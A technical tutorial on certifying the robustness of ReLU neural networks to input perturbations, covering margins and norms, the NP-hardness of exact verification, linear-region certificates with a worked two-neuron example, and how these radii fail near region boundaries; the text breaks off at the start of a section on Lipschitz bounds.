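# Certified robustness of piecewise-linear neural networks to input perturbations

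## What a certified radius is and why ReLU networks allow one

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image or a heart recording, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Small changes to the input can change that prediction. An adversarial perturbation is a change chosen for this purpose, often too slight for a person to notice. In certified robustness, a certificate is a proof that, for one network and one input, no perturbation up to a stated size changes the prediction. The proof holds whether the perturbation comes from an attacker, a loose electrode or sensor noise.

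Infinitely many perturbations cannot be checked one by one, so the proof has to use the network's structure. The ReLU activation keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. As a result, a ReLU network exactly equals an affine function (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant) near almost any input, and a short formula gives the distance from that input to the nearest point where the affine function changes sign. Most of the difficulty comes from the boundaries where the network switches from one affine function to another.

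### Margins, norms and the smallest perturbation

Let f_1(x), …, f_K(x) be the scores of the K classes at an input x, and let c be the class that the network predicts there. The margin is

g(x) = f_c(x) − (the highest score among the other classes).

Adding a perturbation δ to the input does not change c in this formula, and the prediction stays the same as long as g(x + δ) is positive. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores tie.

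Two norms are commonly used to measure the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ ball is a square in two dimensions and a box in more. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, and its ball is a disc or a sphere. For long recordings, the two norms can give very different sizes for the same perturbation, so a radius means little unless its norm is stated. For example, a ten-second ECG lead at 500 samples a second has 5,000 coordinates, and moving all of them by 0.01 is a perturbation of ℓ∞ size 0.01 but ℓ2 size 0.71.

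Each norm has a dual norm, and the dual norm of w measures how steep the affine function w·x + b is. A perturbation δ changes the function by w·δ, and the largest change from any δ of size r is r times the dual norm of w. Under ℓ2, the worst perturbation points along w, and the change is r times the ℓ2 norm of w. Under ℓ∞, the worst perturbation moves every coordinate by r in the direction given by the sign of its weight, so the change is r(|w1| + |w2| + …), which is r times the ℓ1 norm of w. For w = (3, 4), the change is 5r under ℓ2 and 7r under ℓ∞. The distance from x to the nearest point where the function is zero is |w·x + b| divided by the dual norm of w.

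The quantity that every certifier tries to pin down is the solution of a minimisation problem, which Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, state in essentially this form:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to g(x + δ) ≤ 0 and x + δ ∈ C.

Here C is the set of legitimate inputs; for images, it might contain only those with every pixel between 0 and 1. The minimum is the exact radius at x, counting a tie as a change of prediction. If the classifier is linear and C is the whole space, the division above gives the distance for each rival class, and the smallest of these distances is the exact radius. For a network, g is generally not convex and no such formula exists.

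Equivalently, one can fix the radius in advance and ask whether it is safe. The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) defines verification as finding the lowest margin anywhere in the ball; if it is positive against every rival class, the radius is safe. Repeating the test at larger and smaller radii closes in on the exact radius.

### Attacks bound the radius from above, certificates from below

An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the prediction. If it finds one of size 0.3, the exact radius is at most 0.3. If it finds none of that size, one may still exist, as Tang (2022) points out in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, because a better search might find one. A certificate gives a lower bound, so a certified radius of 0.1 means that the exact radius is at least 0.1. If an attack also succeeds at 0.3, the exact radius lies somewhere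 between 0.1 and 0.3.

Zero is always a correct certified radius, so a useful method must also get close to the exact value, while guaranteeing that it never exceeds it. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) report in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that an earlier robustness score, CLEVER, came close to the true minimum in their experiments. They still do not count it as a certificate, because it is an estimate and can exceed the true minimum.

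A certifier is sound if it never certifies a radius larger than the exact one, and complete if, given enough time, it certifies every radius that is in fact safe. If a complete method finishes without certifying a radius, an adversarial perturbation exists within that radius, whereas an incomplete method may also fail because its bounds were too loose. Researchers in the field treat soundness as essential. In the 2026 edition of the annual competition for verification tools, a proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

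A certificate applies to a single input, so researchers summarise a whole test set with certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the certifier proves a given radius. Both conditions are needed because a network can also be robust around an input it misclassifies. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test recordings correctly, a certifier proves the radius for 60 of those, and an attack succeeds within the same radius on 25 of the other 30. Certified accuracy is 60%, and the true share of correct and robust predictions is between 60% and 65% because five recordings remain undecided. The number of undecided recordings depends on the certifier and the attack as well as the network.

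Randomised smoothing, another large family of certificates, certifies a new classifier that averages the network's predictions over random noise in the input, rather than the network itself. Its guarantee is probabilistic, and the user chooses beforehand a small probability, such as 0.1%, that the method will certify an input that is not robust.

### Which layers keep a network piecewise linear

Croce and colleagues call a function piecewise affine if finitely many polytopes (regions with flat sides) cover the input space and the function is affine on each. Such functions are more commonly called piecewise linear, and the polytopes are called linear regions. In a ReLU network, each region corresponds to one pattern of ReLUs that are on (positive input, passed through) and off (negative input, output zero). While the pattern stays the same, each ReLU either always copies its input or always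 outputs zero, so the whole network is one affine function. On a region boundary, some ReLU receives an input of exactly zero.

The class is roomier than it may sound. Adding two piecewise-linear functions, feeding one into another, or taking the larger of the two always gives a piecewise-linear function again, and most of the standard layers of a convolutional network do nothing else:

- Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of zeroing them. It has two straight pieces, like ReLU.
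- Convolution and average pooling multiply their inputs by fixed weights and add up the results, so they are affine.
- Max-pooling keeps the largest of several values. For two values, max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), and longer maxima follow by repetition.
- A residual link adds a layer's input to its output, which is a sum of two piecewise-linear functions.
- Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each feature by a mean and a variance. During training these depend on the current batch, and the layer is not affine. At inference the network uses stored constants, and it is.

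Smoother activations such as ELU and GELU are not piecewise linear. For negative t, ELU (in its usual setting) follows the curve e^t − 1. GELU multiplies t by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and the result is not linear on any interval. Attention, the core operation of Transformers, uses exponentials to compute weights from the input, then multiplies them by other quantities that also depend on the input. Even without the exponentials, a product of two input-dependent quantities is in general at least quadratic, so no finite set of linear pieces reproduces it exactly.

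Certifiers can handle a curved activation by enclosing the curve between straight lines and carrying the resulting bounds through the network, but this loses exactness. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, supports Transformers with bounds of this kind, according to its developers' description in the report by Ladner and colleagues. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) lists ELU among the activations for which exact verification is ∃ℝ-hard, meaning at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Complexity theorists generally expect that problem to be harder than anything in NP, the class that contains exact verification of ReLU networks.

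### What NP-completeness rules out

With finitely many regions, the exact radius is computable in principle. Within one region g is affine, so checking whether it reaches zero inside an ℓ∞ ball is a linear program. Linear programs minimise a linear function under linear inequalities and can be solved in polynomial time. But there can be too many regions to check. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives their growth rate as n^((ℓ−1)d) for a network with ℓ layers, at most n neurons in each hidden layer and d inputs. This is a manageable n² for two inputs and one hidden layer, but the ECG lead has 5,000 inputs, which makes checking every region infeasible. The paper also proves that going through the regions one by one is close to the best possible method in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis,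 a standard assumption about how hard logic problems are.

Deciding whether some perturbation of size at most r changes a ReLU network's prediction is NP-complete. Membership in NP means that every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is the on/off pattern of the ReLUs at the perturbed input, and a linear program checks it. Guy Katz and colleagues published the NP-completeness claim in 2017, but their argument used the perturbed input itself as the proof and gave no limit on how many digits it might need. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, fixed this by using the on/off pattern as the proof instead, and showed that the argument works for any piecewise-linear activation.

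Completeness means that the problem is as hard as any other in NP, and Soltanalian (2026) shows why with a simple construction in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*. The construction starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT formula has m clauses, each of which is true when at least one of three true/false conditions holds, and the task is to decide whether some assignment makes all m true. Soltanalian turns every variable into an input between 0 and 1 and every clause into four ReLUs in a single hidden layer. When the inputs are all zeros and ones, a true clause adds exactly 1/3 to the output and a false clause adds nothing. Rounding a fractional input to zeros and ones never lowers the output, so the output reaches m/3 somewhere in the input box exactly when the formula has a solution. This box is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/2 around (1/2, …, 1/2),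 so a fast exact robustness checker could also solve 3SAT quickly.

Finding a violation is NP-complete, and papers often loosely say the same of "verification". Proving that no violation exists, however, is co-NP-complete, as Wurm (2026) records for output bounds on ReLU networks in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, which is how the competition's organisers settle disagreements between tools. A claim of robustness has no comparably short proof in general.

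Unless P = NP, no method is sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network, even if the networks have only one hidden layer. Approximating the radius is also hard. Weng and colleagues prove that, under the same assumption that P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about ln n of the exact radius, for n neurons and perturbations measured in the ℓ1 norm. Soltanalian finds that the problem remains hard when Gaussian noise is added to every weight and bias, under a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, so the hardness does not depend on finely tuned weights.

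These are all worst-case results, and Soltanalian states that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard. The results also do not apply to methods that are sound but incomplete. With such a method, Weng and colleagues computed certified radii for networks of more than 10,000 neurons in tens of seconds on one processor core. On the small networks where they could compare, the method's radii were two to three times smaller than the exact ones.

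Exact solvers can also do better than the NP-completeness theorem suggests. Inside a small ball, most ReLUs may never change state, and only the unstable ones, which can be either on or off within the ball, increase the number of cases to check. If k ReLUs are unstable, solving at most 2^k linear programs settles the question, which is quick when k is 10 and impossible when k is 1,000. In the 2026 competition, thirteen tools attempted real instances under fixed time limits, with at most six hours for a whole benchmark. Because the problem is NP-complete, however, there is no guarantee that a solver will finish in time on the next network.

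### A network small enough to draw

One network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to compare all the methods:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + 1)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
g = 1 + h1 − 4·h2

One can read it as a two-class classifier that scores class A as 1 + h1 and class B as 4·h2. The input to certify is (0, 0), where h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so g = 2 and the network predicts A.

Two ReLUs allow four on/off patterns, and in this network all four occur.

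| h1 | h2 | Where | Margin g |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x1 > −1 and x1 + x2 < 1 | 2 + x1 |
| on | on | x1 > −1 and x1 + x2 > 1 | 6 − 3x1 − 4x2 |
| off | off | x1 < −1 and x1 + x2 < 1 | 1 |
| off | on | x1 < −1 and x1 + x2 > 1 | 5 − 4x1 − 4x2 |

With x1 on the horizontal axis and x2 on the vertical axis, the region boundaries are the vertical line x1 = −1 and the diagonal line x1 + x2 = 1, which falls from left to right. They cross at (−1, 2) and divide the plane into four wedges. The input (0, 0) is in the wedge below the diagonal and to the right of the vertical line, where h1 is on and h2 is off.

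We can picture g as the height of a surface over the page. To the left of the vertical line and below the diagonal, the surface is flat at height 1. To the right of the vertical line, it rises by one unit for each unit of x1, reaching height 2 over the origin. Beyond the diagonal, it drops steeply. The pieces meet without gaps. On the diagonal, for instance, 2 + x1 and 6 − 3x1 − 4x2 are equal.

The surface reaches height zero only on the far side of the diagonal, along a line with one bend. This line is the decision boundary, and the network predicts B above it. From the upper left, the boundary follows x1 + x2 = 5/4 down to (−1, 9/4), where it meets the vertical region boundary. It then follows 3x1 + 4x2 = 6 down to the right, through (2, 0).

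A simple attack on this network is to raise both inputs from 0 to 1. The margin at (1, 1) is 6 − 3 − 4 = −1, so the prediction changes, and the exact radius at (0, 0) is below 1 in ℓ∞ and below √2 ≈ 1.41 in ℓ2.

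## Computing a radius from the exact affine model around an input

The attack on the small network showed that the exact radius at (0, 0) is below 1 in ℓ∞ and below 1.41 in ℓ2. A lower bound can be computed from the affine function that the network equals around (0, 0) and the distance over which that function stays valid. The on/off pattern of the ReLUs at the input determines both.

### Slopes, offsets and half-spaces

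A ReLU's pre-activation is the number it receives as input. As long as the ReLUs in the earlier layers keep their states, every pre-activation and class score is an affine function of the network's input. Croce and colleagues compute these functions by multiplying the weight matrices, with the rows for inactive ReLUs set to zero. W_k and b_k denote the weights and biases of layer k.

1. Run the network on x and record which ReLUs are on and which are off.
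2. For each hidden layer k, build a mask S_k, a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every ReLU that is on and a 0 for every ReLU that is off. While the pattern holds, multiplying by S_k has the same effect as the layer's ReLUs.
3. Write the pre-activations of the first layer as V_1·x + a_1, with V_1 = W_1 and a_1 = b_1.
4. Go up one layer at a time, with V_(k+1) = W_(k+1) S_k V_k and a_(k+1) = W_(k+1) S_k a_k + b_(k+1). The last layer gives the slopes and offsets of the class scores.
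5. For each hidden neuron, take its row v of V_k and its offset a, and write down the half-space where it keeps its state. If the neuron is on, this is the set of points y with v·y + a ≥ 0. If it is off, the inequality points the other way.

The linear region around x is the intersection of these half-spaces, one for each hidden neuron. A network with 1,000 hidden neurons therefore has 1,000 half-spaces, whatever its depth.

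In the running example at (0, 0), the pre-activations are 1 and −1, so h1 is on and h2 is off. The mask removes h2, which leaves g = 1 + (x1 + 1) = 2 + x1. The two half-spaces are x1 + 1 ≥ 0 and x1 + x2 − 1 ≤ 0, and they intersect in the wedge that contains the origin.

With more layers, a region boundary can bend. Suppose the network had a third ReLU in a second hidden layer, with pre-activation h1 + 2·h2 − 1.5. Around the origin h2 is off, so the pre-activation equals x1 − 0.5 and the third ReLU switches on at the vertical line x1 = 0.5. Beyond the diagonal h2 is on, so the pre-activation becomes 3x1 + 2x2 − 2.5 and the switching line bends at (0.5, 0.5). The half-space x1 − 0.5 ≤ 0 describes only the straight part of this line next to the origin, but no other part borders the region around the origin.

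Two neighbouring regions can also have the same affine function, for example if every path to the output from the neuron that switches between them passes through ReLUs that are off. The method still treats their border as a boundary, so the radius may be smaller than necessary, but it is always sound.

### The distance to a hyperplane

The boundary of each half-space is a hyperplane, the set of points y with w·y + b = 0. The previous section's formula for the distance from x to a hyperplane follows from Hölder's inequality. For any vectors w and δ, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where ‖·‖_q is the dual norm of ‖·‖_p, so 1/p + 1/q = 1.

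A perturbation δ takes x onto the hyperplane exactly when w·(x + δ) + b = 0, that is, when w·δ = −(w·x + b). Putting this into Hölder's inequality gives

‖δ‖_p ≥ |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q.

The right-hand side equals the distance from the input to the hyperplane. No perturbation with a smaller norm can reach the hyperplane, and the worst-case perturbation from the previous section, scaled appropriately, reaches it with exactly this norm.

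Croce and colleagues apply the formula to two sets of hyperplanes. The distance to the nearest region boundary is

d_B(x) = the minimum, over all hidden neurons, of |v·x + a| / ‖v‖_q.

The numerator is the absolute value of the neuron's pre-activation at x, which the forward pass has already computed. Some of the hyperplanes may not touch the region, but the nearest one always does, because the shortest path to it crosses no other hyperplane. If v is zero, the neuron cannot switch anywhere in the region and is excluded from the minimum. If some pre-activation is exactly zero, x lies on a boundary, so d_B is zero and the method cannot certify a positive radius.

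The distance to the decision boundary of the local affine model is

d_D(x) = the minimum, over all classes s other than the predicted class c, of (f_c(x) − f_s(x)) / ‖v_c − v_s‖_q,

where v_c and v_s are the slopes of the two class scores. If the slopes are equal, the two scores never tie in the affine model and class s drops out.

### When the radius is exact

The theorem of Croce and colleagues compares these two distances:

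- If d_D ≤ d_B, then d_D is the exact radius.
- If d_B ≤ d_D, then d_B is a certified radius.

The ball of radius d_B around x lies inside the linear region, so the network and its affine model agree everywhere in the ball. If d_D ≤ d_B, the ball contains a point at distance d_D from x where the affine model has a tie, so the network has a tie there too. The affine model has no tie closer to x, so neither does the network, and d_D is the exact radius.

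If d_B < d_D, the affine model has no tie in the ball of radius d_B, so the network has none there either, and no perturbation of size up to d_B changes the prediction. The exact radius is strictly larger than d_B, because the margin is still positive at every point on the surface of the ball and the network is continuous. The smaller of d_B and d_D is therefore always a sound radius, but the method is incomplete because it stops at the first boundary even when the prediction stays the same well beyond it.

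The running example shows one outcome at (0, 0) and the other at (1, 1). The network predicts B at (1, 1), so the margin is 3x1 + 4x2 − 6, which equals 1 there.

| | (0, 0) in ℓ2 | (0, 0) in ℓ∞ | (1, 1) in ℓ2 | (1, 1) in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to x1 = −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Distance to x1 + x2 = 1 | 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 | 1/2 | 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 | 1/2 |
| d_B | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.5 |
| d_D | 2 | 2 | 1/5 = 0.2 | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 |
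| Result | certified 0.707 | certified 0.5 | exact 0.2 | exact 0.143 |

At (1, 1) the decision boundary is nearer than any region boundary, so the calculation gives the exact radius. The nearest tie is at (0.88, 0.84) in ℓ2 and at (6/7, 6/7) in ℓ∞. At (0, 0) the diagonal region boundary is nearer than the decision boundary. There, the calculation and the attack together bound the exact radius between 0.5 and 1 in ℓ∞ and between 0.707 and 1.41 in ℓ2. The value d_D = 2 exceeds both upper bounds, so it is not a certificate on its own.

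*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same distinction using algebraic geometry. On a single region of a ReLU network, finding the nearest point of the decision boundary means projecting onto a flat surface, which gives only one candidate. All the difficulty comes from how the flat pieces fit together. In a network with polynomial activations, the boundary is curved even on a single piece, so finding the nearest point is already complicated there.

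### The Simplex certificate

Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*, use the same geometry in ℓ2. Their Simplex certificate is min(d_B, d_D), the smaller of the distances to the nearest face of the region and to the nearest decision boundary of the affine model. They prove only that it is a lower bound on the radius. The theorem of Croce and colleagues shows that it is the exact radius whenever d_D is the smaller distance.

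The algorithm builds the region during the forward pass, tracking the current slope matrix and offset vector. At each hidden layer, it appends their rows to a list of inequalities, flipping the sign of each row whose ReLU is off so that every inequality has the form "≥ 0". It then applies the ReLU mask to the matrix and vector and multiplies both by the next weight matrix.

For networks with one hidden layer, Singla and Feizi also tried a bound that ignores region boundaries. It allows every ReLU to be on, off or anything in between, takes the smallest score difference this allows at x, and divides it by an upper limit on the slope that holds for every pattern. On a network with 1,024 hidden neurons that classifies handwritten digits as above or below 5, the Simplex radius was much larger than this bound in every example they plotted. On a network with two hidden layers, the Simplex radius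 for some images was close to the size of the perturbation found by DeepFool, a standard attack, so it must be nearly exact for those images.

### Getting the slopes by forward passes

The masked matrix products suit fully connected networks. They are wasteful for a convolutional layer, because writing its small filter out as a full matrix produces a huge matrix that is mostly zeros. Back-propagation avoids building this matrix but computes the slope of only one neuron at a time, and computing d_B requires the slope of every hidden neuron.

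Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, compute all the slopes using only forward passes. They run the network once on x to find the activation pattern, then replace each ReLU with multiplication by a constant 1 or 0. This gives an affine network that agrees with the original on the region around x. In this network, a neuron's slope in coordinate k is its value at the vector with 1 in coordinate k and 0 elsewhere, minus its value at the zero vector. For d input coordinates this takes d + 1 inputs, which a graphics processor can handle as one batch.

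The running example needs three evaluations, all with the activation pattern fixed at (on, off). The input (0, 0) gives pre-activations h1 = 1 and h2 = −1 and a margin of 2. The same three quantities are 2, 0 and 3 at (1, 0), and 1, 0 and 2 at (0, 1). Subtracting the values at (0, 0) gives the slopes (1, 0) for h1, (1, 1) for h2 and (1, 0) for the margin, as before.

Lee and colleagues count 8 operations for forward passes and 6,000 for back-propagation on a network with four hidden layers of 300 neurons, assuming that parallel work adds no time. In practice it does add time, and the speed-up they measured was about 12. One training step that used every slope took 0.027 seconds with forward passes and 0.31 seconds with back-propagation.

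The method was developed for gradient-based explanations of predictions, not for certifying robustness. Such explanations are of little use if the gradient changes as soon as the input moves slightly, so Lee and colleagues computed d_B, the distance over which the gradient provably stays the same, but not d_D. Since the certified radius is the smaller of the two, their values of d_B are upper limits on the radius the theorem can certify for the same networks.

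One of their experiments classified time series from the Japanese Vowels dataset, which contains speech recordings from nine speakers. Each recording has 12 channels and between 7 and 29 time steps, and the task is to name the speaker. The classifier was a recurrent network with 512 leaky ReLUs, which processes a recording one time step at a time. Each step adds 512 half-spaces, so the longest recordings have nearly 15,000. With ordinary training, the network was 98% accurate, and d_B in ℓ2 had a median of 0.000061 and a maximum of 0.00044 over the test recordings. These distances are in the dataset's own units, because the researchers did not rescale the inputs. Training that favours large regions raised the median to 0.00021 at the same accuracy, and to 0.00125 at 97%. Both gains may be somewhat overstated, because the dataset has no validation set and the researchers chose the training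 settings on the test recordings.

They also computed, for each time step and channel, how far that single value can rise or fall before any leaky ReLU switches. Because the region is convex, if no leaky ReLU has switched at the far end of an interval starting at the input, none switches in between, so bisection finds the limit. For a recording, these limits form a band around the signal that shows where the affine model is most fragile. The band is valid only for changes to one value at a time, not for several values changing together.

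### What the calculation costs

Singla and Feizi's algorithm uses what they describe as a single forward pass, but it carries a matrix with one column for each of the d input coordinates through the layers. The arithmetic is therefore closer to that of d + 1 ordinary passes, the same number that Lee and colleagues need. The algorithm is still very fast for small inputs. Singla and Feizi report 0.0037 seconds for a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, and 0.039 seconds for a network with seven such layers on small colour photographs. For Fast-Lin, the method of Weng and colleagues, they quote 0.73 and 12.7 seconds. Those times come from Weng and colleagues' paper, whose experiments ran on one processor core, so different hardware may explain part of the gap.

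Computation time grows with the length of the input. For the ten-second ECG lead with 5,000 samples, the calculation takes 5,001 forward passes, which is manageable. A colour photograph of 299 × 299 pixels has about 268,000 coordinates, and Lee and colleagues judged the computation too demanding at that size without a cluster of graphics processors. Memory is less of an obstacle than time. Both dual norms are computed from sums over coordinates, so a program can process the coordinates in batches and keep only a running total for each neuron.

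Singla and Feizi give their algorithm only for fully connected networks, while the forward-pass method also handles convolutional, residual and recurrent ones. Max-pooling is possible, but each unit that takes the largest of n values adds n − 1 inequalities, each defining a half-space, because the unit stays in the same state only while the same value remains larger than each of the others. Lee and colleagues recommend average pooling or convolutions with larger strides instead, because neither adds any inequalities.

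If inputs must stay in a fixed range, as pixel values must, the nearest point on a hyperplane may be out of range, which can make the true distance longer than the simple formula gives. Croce and colleagues compute the true distance by solving a convex problem in one variable. They first sort the hyperplanes by the simple formula, which never exceeds the true distance, so they can usually stop after solving the problem for a few hyperplanes. Accounting for the range raised their lower bounds by 20% on average.

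### How large the radii come out

As networks grow, the radii become too small to be useful long before the calculation becomes impractical, because every hidden neuron adds a boundary and d_B is the distance to the nearest one. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, prove that in a randomly initialised network the average distance to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of neurons N. The total area of the boundaries grows in proportion to N, and the points within a small distance ε of a boundary fill a volume of roughly ε times that area, so they make up only a small part of the input space until ε reaches about 1/N.

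The theorem gives only a lower limit on the distance, but the distances measured in their experiments were close to it. For fully connected networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the average ℓ2 distance stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training. This fits the results of Lee and colleagues, whose digit classifier with 1,200 hidden neurons had a median d_B of 0.0006, or 0.72/N, with ordinary training. Changing one pixel by a single grey level (1/255, or about 0.0039) is a perturbation more than six times that median.

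According to *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026), Humayun and colleagues found that late in training the linear regions migrate away from the data points and towards the decision boundary, which should increase d_B at the data. Hanin and Rolnick saw the distance grow early in training and then shrink again, but they followed their networks for only about 20 epochs.

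Croce and colleagues counted how often d_D ≤ d_B, which makes the ℓ2 radius exact. They compared ordinary training with training that adds a regulariser, a penalty that pushes both kinds of boundary away from the training points. The fully connected networks in the table have one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons.

| Share of test images with an exact radius | Fully connected, ordinary | Fully connected, regularised | Convolutional, ordinary | Convolutional, regularised |
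|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.02% | 0.20% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.37% | 11.22% | 0.00% | 0.09% |
| German traffic signs | 1.12% | 99.97% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

With ordinary training, exact radii are rare everywhere, and Croce and colleagues write that the regions are then too small for meaningful guarantees. The traffic-sign network has large regions, and its exact radii allowed a test of the Carlini–Wagner attack, one of the strongest at the time. On 12,596 images with a known exact radius, the attack's perturbation was at least 10% larger than that radius for 18.5% of the images, and 235% larger in the worst case. The attack also took almost ten times as long as the exact calculation.

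Where the radius is only a lower bound, it can be much smaller than the radius other methods prove. For the regularised digit network, the theorem gave an average ℓ2 radius of 0.22, while a method by Wong and Kolter, which bounds the network across region boundaries, proved 0.69. Croce and colleagues increased the theorem's radius by also checking neighbouring regions. They flip the state of the ReLU that switches at the nearest region boundary, compute the affine model on the other side, check how close its decision boundary is to the input, and repeat with the next region boundary. Checking at most five neighbouring regions raised the digit network's average to 0.29. For the traffic-sign network, all three calculations gave 0.69.

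## How that radius goes wrong at region boundaries

The smaller of d_B and d_D is always a sound radius, but it is often close to zero. Using d_D alone gives a larger radius that may be unsound, and estimating the network's slopes from random samples can also fail. The running example shows each failure in numbers. All radii in this section use the ℓ2 norm unless stated otherwise.

### Trusting the affine model beyond its region

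Around (0, 0) the network equals 2 + x1, which reaches zero at (−2, 0), so the affine model's nearest change of prediction is at distance 2. The affine model has a margin of 2.72 at the point (0.72, 0.96), which is only 1.2 from the origin. In the network, h1 = 1.72 and h2 = 0.68 at that point, so the margin is 1 + 1.72 − 2.72 = 0. The exact radius is therefore at most 1.2.

The affine model is also wrong at (−2, 0), where it predicts a tie. The first ReLU switches off at x1 = −1, and beyond that line the margin is constant at 1, so the network still predicts A at (−2, 0).

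The error comes from the ReLUs that switch on the way. Beyond the diagonal, as long as h1 stays on, the network equals the affine model minus 4(x1 + x2 − 1). At (0.72, 0.96) this correction is 4 × 0.68 = 2.72, which cancels the margin exactly. If h2 had an outgoing weight of −0.01 instead of −4, crossing the diagonal would hardly matter. Neither d_B, which counts all region boundaries equally, nor d_D, which leaves them out, depends on this weight.

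The error can be infinite. Suppose the input to certify is (−2, 0). Both ReLUs are off near it, so the margin there is constant at 1. The affine model therefore has no tie, and d_D is infinite. But the network's margin is zero at (−0.56, 1.92), which is 2.4 away. The region certificate gives d_B = 1, which is correct.

Croce and colleagues trained some networks with a penalty on small d_D alone and others with penalties on both distances. For a traffic-sign network with ten hidden layers, the method of Wong and Kolter proved an average radius of 0.12 with the d_D penalty alone and 0.64 with both. The network trained with the d_D penalty alone was less robust, because the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average perturbation of only 0.48 to fool it, less than the radius proved for the other network. On a digit network with one hidden layer, the proven radius was 0.35 with the d_D penalty alone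 and 0.69 with both, but the attack needed an average perturbation of 1.69 in either case, so the missing penalty may only have made the network harder to certify.

### Inputs that lie on a region boundary

At (1, 0), the input to the second ReLU is exactly zero. The ReLU outputs zero whether it is treated as on or off, so the margin is 3 in both cases, but the slope of the margin is (1, 0) if the ReLU is treated as off and (−3, −4) if it is treated as on.

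At a boundary, automatic differentiation, the software technique that computes slopes, has to use the slope of one piece. PyTorch and TensorFlow set the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0, which selects the "off" piece and gives a distance of 3/1 = 3. The "on" piece gives 3/5 = 0.6, and the network's margin does reach zero at that distance, at the point (1.36, 0.48).

Croce and colleagues count a ReLU at zero as off, while Singla and Feizi count it as on. Their convention gives the right distance at (1, 0), but only because of how the network is written. The identity ReLU(t) = t + ReLU(−t) lets us rewrite h2 without changing the network's outputs. Counting the ReLU as on then selects the flatter piece and gives the wrong distance, 3.

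The certificate itself is safe under either convention because d_B is zero at (1, 0), so the smaller of the two distances is also zero. Lee and colleagues note that this holds whichever piece the program uses. But a certified radius of zero gives no useful guarantee for an input whose exact radius is 0.6.

Computing the affine model on every piece that touches the input gives a better answer. Two pieces touch (1, 0), and the next region boundary, x1 = −1, is 2 away. Inside the disc of radius 2, the margin therefore equals one of two affine functions, and neither reaches zero closer than 0.6 to the input. The network has a tie at (1.36, 0.48), which is 0.6 from the input, so the exact radius is 0.6. If k ReLUs receive exactly zero, up to 2^k pieces can touch the input, so this method is practical only when k is small.

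Croce and colleagues assume that inputs never lie on a boundary, because boundaries have no volume. This holds with probability one for inputs from a continuous distribution, but it can fail for real recordings. If a program pads a short recording with zeros, a convolution with zero bias produces pre-activations of exactly zero throughout the padding, so d_B is zero for the whole recording.

### Why the nearest boundary is so close

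Even when no ReLU's input is exactly zero, at least one is usually very close. For a rough calculation, suppose that the distances from an input to N hyperplanes are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each distance exceeds r with probability 1 − r, so all of them do with probability (1 − r)^N. The median distance to the nearest hyperplane is therefore 0.29 with two hyperplanes and 0.0006 with 1,200.

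That equals the median distance Lee and colleagues measured on their digit classifier with 1,200 hidden neurons. The match is partly luck, because real distances are neither independent nor evenly spread. In their full results for ordinary training, the distance varies widely between test inputs but is tiny for all of them.

| d_B in ℓ2 | Lowest quarter below | Median | Highest quarter above | Largest |
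|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0013 | 0.0091 |
| Japanese vowels, recurrent | 0.000023 | 0.000061 | 0.000113 | 0.000438 |

The largest d_B among the 10,000 digit images is 0.0091, equivalent to changing a single pixel by little more than two grey levels. No two of the images shared a linear region, so the affine model at one image was never valid at another.

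The distances are even smaller in ℓ∞. The ℓ1 norm of a slope is at least its ℓ2 norm and at most √d times as large, so the ℓ∞ distance to a hyperplane is at least 1/√d of the ℓ2 distance and at most equal to it. For the 784 pixels of a digit image, √d is 28, so the median d_B in ℓ∞ is between 0.00002 and 0.0006.

These radii are sound but far below the exact ones. For an ordinarily trained digit network with 1,024 hidden neurons, Croce and colleagues showed that the average exact radius is between 0.34 and 0.98. That is several hundred times larger than the radii in the table, though the comparison is only approximate because their network has one hidden layer and the one in the table has four. Most region boundaries near an input evidently change the margin very little.

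### Slopes that sampling misses

One way past the boundaries is to ask how steep the network gets anywhere in a ball. Let L be the largest slope of the margin in the ball of radius R around x, measured in the dual norm. This number is the local Lipschitz constant. The margin cannot fall by more than L for each unit of distance, so it stays positive up to

min(g(x)/L, R).

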